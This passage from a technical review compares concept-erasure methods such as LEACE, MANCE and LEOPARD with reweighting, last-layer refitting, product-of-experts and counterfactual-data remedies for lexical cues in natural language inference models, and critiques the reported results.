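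A model can be robust to the cue and still encode it, as an invented example shows. Suppose one number in a representation is t = y + 0.5c, where y is the task signal and c is the cue, and a second number is c alone. A classifier that uses only t depends on the cue, but one that uses the score t − 0.5c recovers y exactly. Its answers are independent of the cue, even though it gives the cue a large weight. Setting the second number to zero without also changing t would make the classifier depend on the cue again.

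Mendelson and Belinkov's result does not establish that their models worked this way. Training might, for instance, have made the cue easier to extract as a side effect of learning which examples call for less confident predictions. But the result does mean that recovering the cue with a probe is not evidence that debiasing failed. Failing to recover it is not evidence of robustness either, since an earlier layer may already have turned the cue into a contradiction score. Determining whether a model uses negation requires varying the negation in its inputs and checking whether its answers change.

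A model trained to be robust may therefore contain more information for an eraser to remove, but show less bad behaviour to correct. Combining robust training with erasure could then do harm if the eraser removes information that the classifier needs to correct for the cue. In the example, a linear eraser fitted to balanced data would avoid this because it would also remove the cue from t.

### What linear erasure leaves for nonlinear classifiers

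How much a nonlinear classifier can still recover after linear erasure has to be measured by experiment. In the most extensive such experiment, *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, July 2026) compared erasers in 119 settings, none of which involved NLI. Of these, 80 used photographs of faces and 39 used text. The text settings covered three concepts in each of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The concepts were sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), a person's gender in biographies, and the safety of answers.

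Their eraser, MANCE, assumes that natural representations occupy only a small, curved part of the available space. An edit that leaves this region may damage information that nobody thought to test for. The method therefore edits each representation in small steps:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept, and compute the direction in which a change to the representation would affect its prediction most.
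2. Find the nearest natural representations and the main directions in which they differ from each other.
3. Keep only the part of the edit that lies along those directions, giving more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more.
4. Reduce the representation's component along the resulting direction, but move no further than a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.
5. Repeat, retraining the neural network every eight rounds.

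The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. The next table compares it with linear erasers on the text settings. Leakage is the accuracy of a newly trained neural probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. For each setting, Avitan and colleagues also trained a classifier on a concept that should survive erasure, such as profession when they erased gender, and limited how much accuracy that classifier could lose.

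| Eraser | Leakage, loss of at most 1 point | Settings at chance | Leakage, loss of at most 5 points | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 points | 5 of 38 | 18.6 points | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 points | 7 of 38 | 13.7 points | 8 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without the restriction to natural directions | 5.7 points | 7 of 20 | 10.0 points | 11 of 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 points | 19 of 33 | 0.0 points | 34 of 38 |

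(The total in each "at chance" column is the number of settings in which the eraser stayed within the limit. Leakage is an average over those settings.)

LEACE prevented linear classifiers from recovering the concept, but a small neural network could still recover much of it. The third row is meant to show the value of staying near natural representations, but that version also replaced the individual step sizes with a single fixed one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect.

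The near-perfect figures for MANCE++ call for some caution. Avitan and colleagues chose the best step of each run by its results on the test data, which favours iterative methods over LEACE, which has only one step. MANCE++ also reduced the gender probe's accuracy to chance in 12 of 13 models while profession accuracy fell by at most 5 points, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation between gender and profession. In the version of the biographies that Jacovi and colleagues used, 9% of nurses and 62% of attorneys were men, so a representation that still reveals the profession should normally allow a better-than-chance guess at the gender. The probe trained for at most 200 steps and may have missed the remaining gender information.

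### Matching whole distributions

A method from July 2025 suggests a much higher price for removing nonlinear information. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, kept the eraser itself linear but made its goal stricter. LEACE gives the groups equal means. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for a projection after which the groups have the same distribution altogether. It measures the remaining difference with the maximum mean discrepancy,

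MMD² = S₁₁ + S₀₀ − 2S₁₀,

where S₁₁ and S₀₀ are the average similarities between two representations from the same group, and S₁₀ is the average similarity between representations from different groups. The similarity comes from Gaussian functions that are large for nearby representations and approach zero for distant ones. With such a function, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. LEOPARD lowers it by gradient descent, and the user decides how many dimensions to keep. A variant applies a version of LEACE first, because the main method has difficulty removing strong linear signals.

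The table gives results for BERT's representations of 399,423 biographies. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that erase a concept with a multi-layer neural network.

| Eraser | Gender, neural probe | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
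| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Always guessing the most common value | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Hiding gender from a neural probe lowered profession accuracy by at least 14 points. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment on the same kind of data, using RLACE to hide gender from a linear probe lowered profession accuracy by 0.2 points. Part of the difference is unavoidable because gender and profession are correlated, and part comes from using a linear projection to remove a nonlinear pattern, which requires discarding hundreds of dimensions.

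The method did worse at removing markers of race from tweets. With 15 dimensions left, a probe still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, and sentiment accuracy had fallen from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM lowered the probe's accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger did not test NLI either.

Nonlinear erasure is usually unnecessary directly before an NLI model's linear final layer. It would be relevant earlier in the network, particularly for overlap, which may not be linearly detectable there. Even there, the two papers provide only indirect evidence, because both evaluated the altered representations with newly trained probes and classifiers instead of running the rest of the original network on them.

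### Side effects on unrelated tasks

An eraser may also damage abilities that no one measured. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) looked for such damage in document embeddings, which search engines and clustering programs use to compare texts. These embeddings often place two documents close together because they share a source or language, even if their subjects differ. The researchers used LEACE to remove source and language information from ten embedding models.

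Erasers sometimes helped greatly on the data used to fit them. In one test, models had to find the French version of a German court summary, or the reverse, in a mixed collection. E5-base ranked the right document first in 17.8% of cases before erasure and 74.8% after. Every model also got better at sorting American bills and newspaper articles by subject.

Fan and colleagues then tested two of these erasers, one for bills and newspapers and one for two sources of legal summaries, with two models on unrelated benchmarks. On five legal retrieval tasks, no score fell by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest gain was 0.021. Results were similar on three news retrieval tasks and eight tests of sentence similarity. Removing the direction of greatest variance instead lowered the legal retrieval scores drastically, although this cruder method had also helped on some of the original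 data.

These results support the idea that a map which removes one direction and otherwise changes as little as possible preserves most other information. But they provide little evidence about suppression on new data, because an eraser that had no effect on the benchmarks would also have left the scores unchanged. The setting is also more favourable than NLI. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that subject and source are uncorrelated, whereas negation and contradiction are correlated in MultiNLI. Within the test data, erasure tended to help more when the direction of greatest variance accounted for a larger share of the total variance (correlation 0.79). A language can account for a large share of an embedding's variance, but it is unknown whether negation or overlap ever does in an NLI model.

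Removing information about the source of English news articles did not improve results when the articles came from dozens of outlets, many with only a few articles each. Fan and colleagues also noted that an earlier study of multilingual search had mixed results with LEACE.

### Erasure as an explanation of a model's answers

If erasing a concept measured how much a model relies on it, the size of the effect should agree with what happens when the concept really changes in the text. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, tested this in January 2026. They built datasets from explicit causal models, so that they knew how every text came about. In one of them, the task was to identify a disease from a patient's description of symptoms:

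1. A program chose a disease and drew the symptoms from it according to fixed rules.
2. GPT-4o wrote a forum post with those symptoms, following a given outline and the details of an invented author.
3. The program changed one symptom, updated anything that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write the post again from the same outline and author.
4. The explained model labelled both posts. The difference between its two sets of probabilities was the true effect of the symptom on that model.

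They then compared this effect with the estimates of several explanation methods. For LEACE, the estimate was the change in the model's probabilities after erasing the symptom from its representation. LEACE's average error was 0.65, where zero is perfect. The best method had an error of 0.36 on the same dataset. It used similar posts that had the other value of the symptom, with similarity judged by a model fine-tuned on the task.

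A second score measured how often a method correctly ordered the effects of two changes. LEACE scored 0.46, slightly worse than random ordering, and the best method scored 0.75. The comparison isn't exact because LEACE needs access to a model's internals, so Toker and colleagues could apply it to only some of their five models. LEACE did better at ranking symptoms by overall importance. In one published example, two of its top three symptoms were correct.

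These results weaken the case for using the effect of erasure to measure how much a classifier relies on a concept. They do not show that LEACE is a poor remedy for that reliance, because an eraser can make a classifier ignore a symptom even if the effect of doing so does not predict how the classifier would have responded to a different text.

Toker and colleagues used LEACE only on the disease data, because a symptom can be absent. Their other datasets contained concepts such as gender and occupation, which have no "absent" state and can only change from one value to another. They considered erasure ill-defined for such concepts, at least as a way of estimating the effect of a change.

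Even for a concept that can be absent, LEACE moves both groups to the average of all representations, m = m₀ + p(m₁ − m₀), rather than to m₀, the average without the cue. Here m₁ is the average with the cue and p is the share of pairs that have it. About 15% of MultiNLI pairs have negation in the hypothesis, so erasure would move the average pair with negation 85% of the way towards the average pair without it, and the average pair without negation 15% of the way in the other direction. A hypothesis either contains negation or does not, so no text that one could show the model for comparison matches the result. The difference from true absence is small when the cue is rare but large when it is balanced.

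The warning applies more strongly to overlap. A hypothesis that shares no words with its premise is not a neutral "absent" state, because low overlap is itself a cue for non-entailment. If the eraser uses a label for full overlap, the "absent" group mixes very different degrees of overlap. If it uses the share of repeated words instead, erasure makes every pair resemble one with average overlap, and that average depends on the dataset. It is therefore not well defined how a model would answer "without overlap", but one can test how its answer changes between two stated degrees of overlap by rewriting the hypothesis with synonyms.

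## How erasure compares with reweighting, retraining and counterfactual data

Other methods of dealing with lexical cues leave the cue in the representation and change how the model learns to use it. They give some training pairs more weight, retrain part of the network or add new pairs. Most need the same cue labels as erasure, so they are realistic alternatives to it.

In the two-feature example, group DRO, refitting on balanced data and product of experts all lead to a classifier that uses only z₁, the measure of contradiction. Its worst-group accuracy is about 20 points higher than after complete erasure at both noise levels, because these remedies don't have to remove the cue from the features. But the example favours them because it has plenty of minority pairs and represents the cue and the task as separate features.

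### Group DRO and just train twice

Instead of the average loss, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of (average loss in group g),

where θ stands for the network's weights. Training repeats three steps:

1. Compute the average loss of each group in a batch of training pairs.
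2. Raise the weight of groups with a high loss, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Update the network to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.

For MultiNLI, the groups are the six combinations of label and negation. A large network can fit nearly every training pair, which leaves no group with a high enough loss to guide training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to limit how closely the network fitted the data. With early stopping, group DRO reached 77.7% accuracy in the worst group and 81.4% on average, compared with 65.7% and 82.5% for ordinary training. It would be hard for any method that erases negation to match that 12-point gain in the worst group with an average drop of only about one point.

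Just train twice (JTT) does not need cue labels for the training pairs. It trains an ordinary model, collects the training pairs that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with more weight on those pairs. If the first model relied on a cue, many of its errors will be minority examples. But the errors also include difficult or mislabelled pairs, which get more weight too.

### Refitting the last layer on balanced data

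Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is the closest alternative to erasure because it also leaves the network frozen. It refits only the final linear classifier, on the representations of training pairs selected so that all combinations of label and cue are equally common.

In the balanced data, the cue no longer helps predict the label, so the classifier gains nothing by using a number that encodes only the cue as evidence. That number stays in the representation, however, and the classifier can still use it to correct another number, as in the earlier score t − 0.5c.

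Erasure and refitting on balanced data differ most when the cue and the task share a direction. Suppose the representation is a single number, t = y + 0.5c + noise, where the label y and the cue c are each ±1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier refitted on balanced data keeps t, and is right on 99.9% of majority pairs, where y and c match, and 84.1% of minority pairs, where they differ. A complete linear eraser has to delete t, even when fitted to balanced data, which reduces the classifier to chance accuracy. Refitting keeps some dependence on the cue when removing it would lower overall accuracy.

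### Product of experts

Product of experts (PoE) trains the main model together with a weak model that sees only the cues. During training, it multiplies their probabilities and rescales the result:

p(label) ∝ p_main(label | sentence pair) × p_cue(label | cues).

Training minimises the loss of this product, and one discards the cue model afterwards.

Suppose that, for a hypothesis with a negation word, the cue model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. If the main model still gives all three labels equal probability, the product has the same probabilities as the cue model. The error on the correct label is then only 0.2 if that label is contradiction, so the pair changes the main model little, but 0.9 if it is entailment. Ordinary training would give an error of 0.67 in both cases. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs that the cue model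 gets wrong, and learning the same cues reduces its loss less than it would in ordinary training.

### Results on MultiNLI and HANS

Ravuru and Srivastava compared these methods on BERT and RoBERTa, using the surface patterns whose influence they had confirmed by editing sentences. They trained each model three times on MultiNLI. Besides PoE and JTT, they tested:

- PoE with group weights, which also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.
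- SCER, which combines a loss for the worst group with a penalty on directions in the representation associated with negation.
- DFR with fine-tuning, which updates the whole network on the balanced groups.
- LEACE, which they used to erase the confirmed patterns.

They did not test group DRO. The table gives average accuracy for BERT. The HANS figures for non-entailments are averages over the three heuristics, and the figures for entailments are calculated from those averages and the overall scores.

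| Method | SNLI | MultiNLI, worst negation group | HANS, entailments | HANS, non-entailments | HANS, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.1% | 62.1% | 99.4% | 5.4% | 52.4% |
| PoE | 80.2% | 71.3% | 94.8% | 32.9% | 63.8% |
| PoE with group weights | 80.0% | 73.2% | 93.5% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| SCER | 80.3% | 73.9% | 97.9% | 21.3% | 59.6% |
| DFR with fine-tuning | 79.6% | 68.6% | 97.3% | 16.3% | 56.8% |
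| JTT | 75.4% | 62.5% | 85.2% | 31.2% | 58.2% |
| LEACE | 62.6% | 35.2% | 74.6% | 40.1% | 57.3% |

PoE was among the most effective methods, and it lowered accuracy on MultiNLI only slightly, from 84.6% to 83.7%. Accuracy on the non-entailments that test lexical overlap rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, but the size of this gain is very uncertain because the three runs ranged from 37.4% to 74.7%. PoE still misclassified most non-entailments in the subsequence and constituent groups, where its accuracy was only 15.3% and 29.0%.

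It is less clear that PoE worked by targeting overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran it once with only single words as cues, chosen by how strongly they were associated with a label. A model of those cues cannot detect overlap, yet accuracy on the same non-entailments reached 40.1%. SCER also improved these scores, although its only cue was negation. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the model rely less on easy training pairs in general.

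The worst negation group, neutral pairs with a negation word, contained only 87 pairs, so one pair changes its accuracy by more than a point. SCER's lead over both versions of PoE is too small to mean much. The gains of nine to twelve points over ordinary training are more convincing. They are close to what Sagawa and colleagues achieved with group DRO, though on different test pairs.

RoBERTa had less room for improvement. PoE with group weights raised its overall score on HANS from 74.5% to 78.6%, and both PoE versions and SCER raised its worst-group accuracy from 71.3% to 77.0%. JTT lowered its HANS score by two points.

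### Why the frozen networks did worst

Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase natural overlap and scored the model on HANS, which is an exception to the earlier statement that nobody had done so. The result was poor. For BERT, LEACE gave the highest accuracy on non-entailments in the table, but accuracy fell by 25 points on entailments and about 15 points on MultiNLI. This fits the earlier prediction that erasing overlap would affect HANS results much like raising the threshold for answering "entailment".

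LEACE did much less damage to RoBERTa. Accuracy on SNLI fell only from 84.3% to 82.3%, and worst-group accuracy did not change. Accuracy on HANS non-entailments rose from 50.5% to 72.4%, but the overall HANS score fell from 74.5% to 71.6% because accuracy on entailments dropped from 98% with ordinary training to about 71% (calculated as in the table). The paper gives 59% for entailments, which does not fit its other figures.

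The loss on BERT is much larger than the loss estimated earlier for erasing negation alone. This may be partly because the eraser targeted nine patterns, including three measures of overlap that predict entailment. Together, the nine patterns predict the label better than negation does, so erasing them all should remove more task information. The implementation may also have contributed. The paper describes its eraser in one sentence as an orthogonal projection, which LEACE generally is not, and does not report whether the classifier was refitted. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what LEACE could achieve on HANS under better conditions.

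DFR with a frozen network also failed on BERT. It lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.4 points and worst-group accuracy to 37.9%, almost as low as with LEACE, without improving robustness. On RoBERTa, it changed little. Results also depended on the penalty on large weights. With a penalty that sets many weights to zero, accuracy on MultiNLI ranged from 51.5% to 79.7% across the three BERT runs.

Ravuru and Srivastava suggested that the patterns are spread too widely across the three labels for a new linear layer to correct them. Another reason may be that they balanced a separate sample for each pattern and then combined the samples. A sample balanced for overlap can still contain too many contradictions with negation words, so the combined data may not be balanced for any pattern.

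By another measure, DFR did reduce BERT's dependence on the patterns. When the researchers edited a pattern out of a sentence, the probability of the associated label changed 62% less after DFR than after ordinary training. The reduction for PoE was 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. But a classifier whose probabilities had become less informative would also react less to the edit, so this measure should be read alongside accuracy.

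Both forms of DFR on BERT used the same balanced groups, but only the form that updated the whole network raised worst-group accuracy. This suggests that BERT's last-layer representation after ordinary training may be a poor starting point for any repair, including erasure. However, the way the frozen version was fitted may also have contributed to its failure.

A frozen network is sometimes less of an obstacle. In CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, the cues included mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation. Ordinary BERT scored 59.0% on its worst group. LEACE raised this to 65.4% and DFR to 71.8%, the best of any method tested. Ravuru and Srivastava thought DFR succeeded because the network already separated toxic comments from others well.

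LEACE did more harm when the patterns expressed what the model was meant to predict. In one run on film reviews, erasing eight patterns of words such as "terrible" and "excellent" lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%, while DFR with the same patterns left it at 91.9%. DFR could keep using the sentiment that these words convey, but LEACE had to remove any information that linearly predicted the patterns.

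### JSE and the reweighting methods

In 2023, Holstege and colleagues compared their eraser, JSE, with three reweighting methods: group DRO, JTT and group-weighted ERM, which multiplies each example's loss by a weight that is larger for rarer groups. They reported that JSE was competitive with these methods on all their datasets, and that it was the first concept-removal method to achieve this.

The MultiNLI comparison used the planted "!!", so it does not show how JSE would compare on negation. At 90% agreement, JSE recovered less than half of the worst-group accuracy lost to the correlation. If reweighting did no better than JSE there, it also left much of that loss uncorrected.

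JSE requires both cue and task labels, as group DRO does, so it has no advantage there. Removing a cue direction is meant to improve accuracy on new data, as reweighting is, but also to let people control which concepts a model uses, which Holstege and colleagues saw as JSE's main benefit. That control depends on finding the right direction, and their MultiNLI results leave doubt about whether JSE did.

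### Reweighting by confidence on SNLI

Two recent studies used SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, and ELECTRA-small, which has only 14 million parameters. Their results are not directly comparable with those on MultiNLI.

In April 2026, Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reported that accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Despite the title, the method does not multiply the two models' probabilities. It trains the main model with a weight on each pair of

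w = 1 / (confidenceᵏ + ε), with k = 1.5,

where the confidence is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label, and ε is a small constant.

The weight in this formula doesn't depend on whether the confident prediction is correct. If the hypothesis-only model confidently predicts contradiction for "Nobody is swimming in the pool", the pair gets a low weight even when the premise makes the hypothesis true. Real product-of-experts training would give such minority examples more influence.

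The drop in agreement is also hard to interpret. An error-free model would agree with the hypothesis-only model as often as the hypothesis-only model is right, but Mathew gives that accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. If it is 45.8%, the new model's agreement is close to that of an error-free model. If it is 57.7%, agreement was already below that of an error-free model before the drop, so the drop would not be an improvement. The study therefore provides little evidence that the method reduces reliance on cues.

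### Counterfactual data

Counterfactual training adds pairs in which the cue is still present but the correct label is different. In December 2025, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* automated this for SNLI:

1. A program searched for two-word phrases that were both common and strongly associated with one label. "Nobody is" occurred in 1,784 contradictions and never with another label.
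2. For sampled pairs with such phrases, a language model changed the premise as little as possible so that the label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. For "The boys are outside", it wrote a premise in which two boys jump on a trampoline inside, which turned an entailment into a contradiction.
3. Two language models checked the new pairs, and the program kept only those on which they agreed.
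4. The NLI model continued training on 14,631 original pairs, their 14,631 counterfactuals and 29,262 other SNLI pairs. A new random sample of these other pairs in every pass kept the model from forgetting the original data.

When counterfactual data gives the same hypothesis two different labels, the model must use the premise to get both pairs right. The words remain available, so the model can learn when "nobody" makes a hypothesis false and when it does not, which it cannot learn from erasure.

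The study measured consistency, the share of cases in which a model labels both the original and its counterfactual correctly. Training on the new data raised consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. But the counterfactual test set came from the same procedure as the new training data and targeted many of the same kinds of phrases, so the gain may be smaller on sentences written by people or on a challenge set such as HANS.

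Of the 15 phrases most strongly associated with contradiction, only five contained a negation word. Others included "is sleeping" and "at home". The method did not target word overlap, but changing a few words of a premise while reversing the label should make high overlap less informative. The method may also introduce a new imbalance, because none of the counterfactuals were meant to be neutral. If the original pairs were evenly divided among the labels, only a sixth of the combined contrast set would be neutral.

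### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Cue labels | Task labels | What one trains | Guarantee | Effect on a cue the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | Whole network | None on new data | Cue stays available |
| DFR | Yes | Yes | Last layer | None on new data | Cue stays available to the new classifier |
| Product of experts | Yes, or a cue model such as a hypothesis-only one | Yes | Whole network and a small cue model | None on new data | Cue stays available, but pairs it predicts well count less |
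| JTT | Not for the training pairs | Yes | Whole network, twice | None on new data | Cue stays available |
| Counterfactual data | A list of cues to target | Yes, including for the new pairs | Whole network | None on new data | Model can learn when the cue matters |
| LEACE | Yes | Only to refit the classifier | Nothing, or the last layer | Cue linearly undetectable in the fitting data | Removes all linear information about the cue |
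| TC-LEACE | Yes | Yes | Nothing, or the last layer | Equal means within each label in the fitting data | Removes mean differences due to the cue within each label |

LEACE needs the least training and is the only remedy in the table that can work without task labels. For NLI, these advantages are small, because MultiNLI already has task labels and fine-tuning a BERT-sized model takes little compute. They matter more for a large model that cannot be retrained, but most of the results above come from small models.
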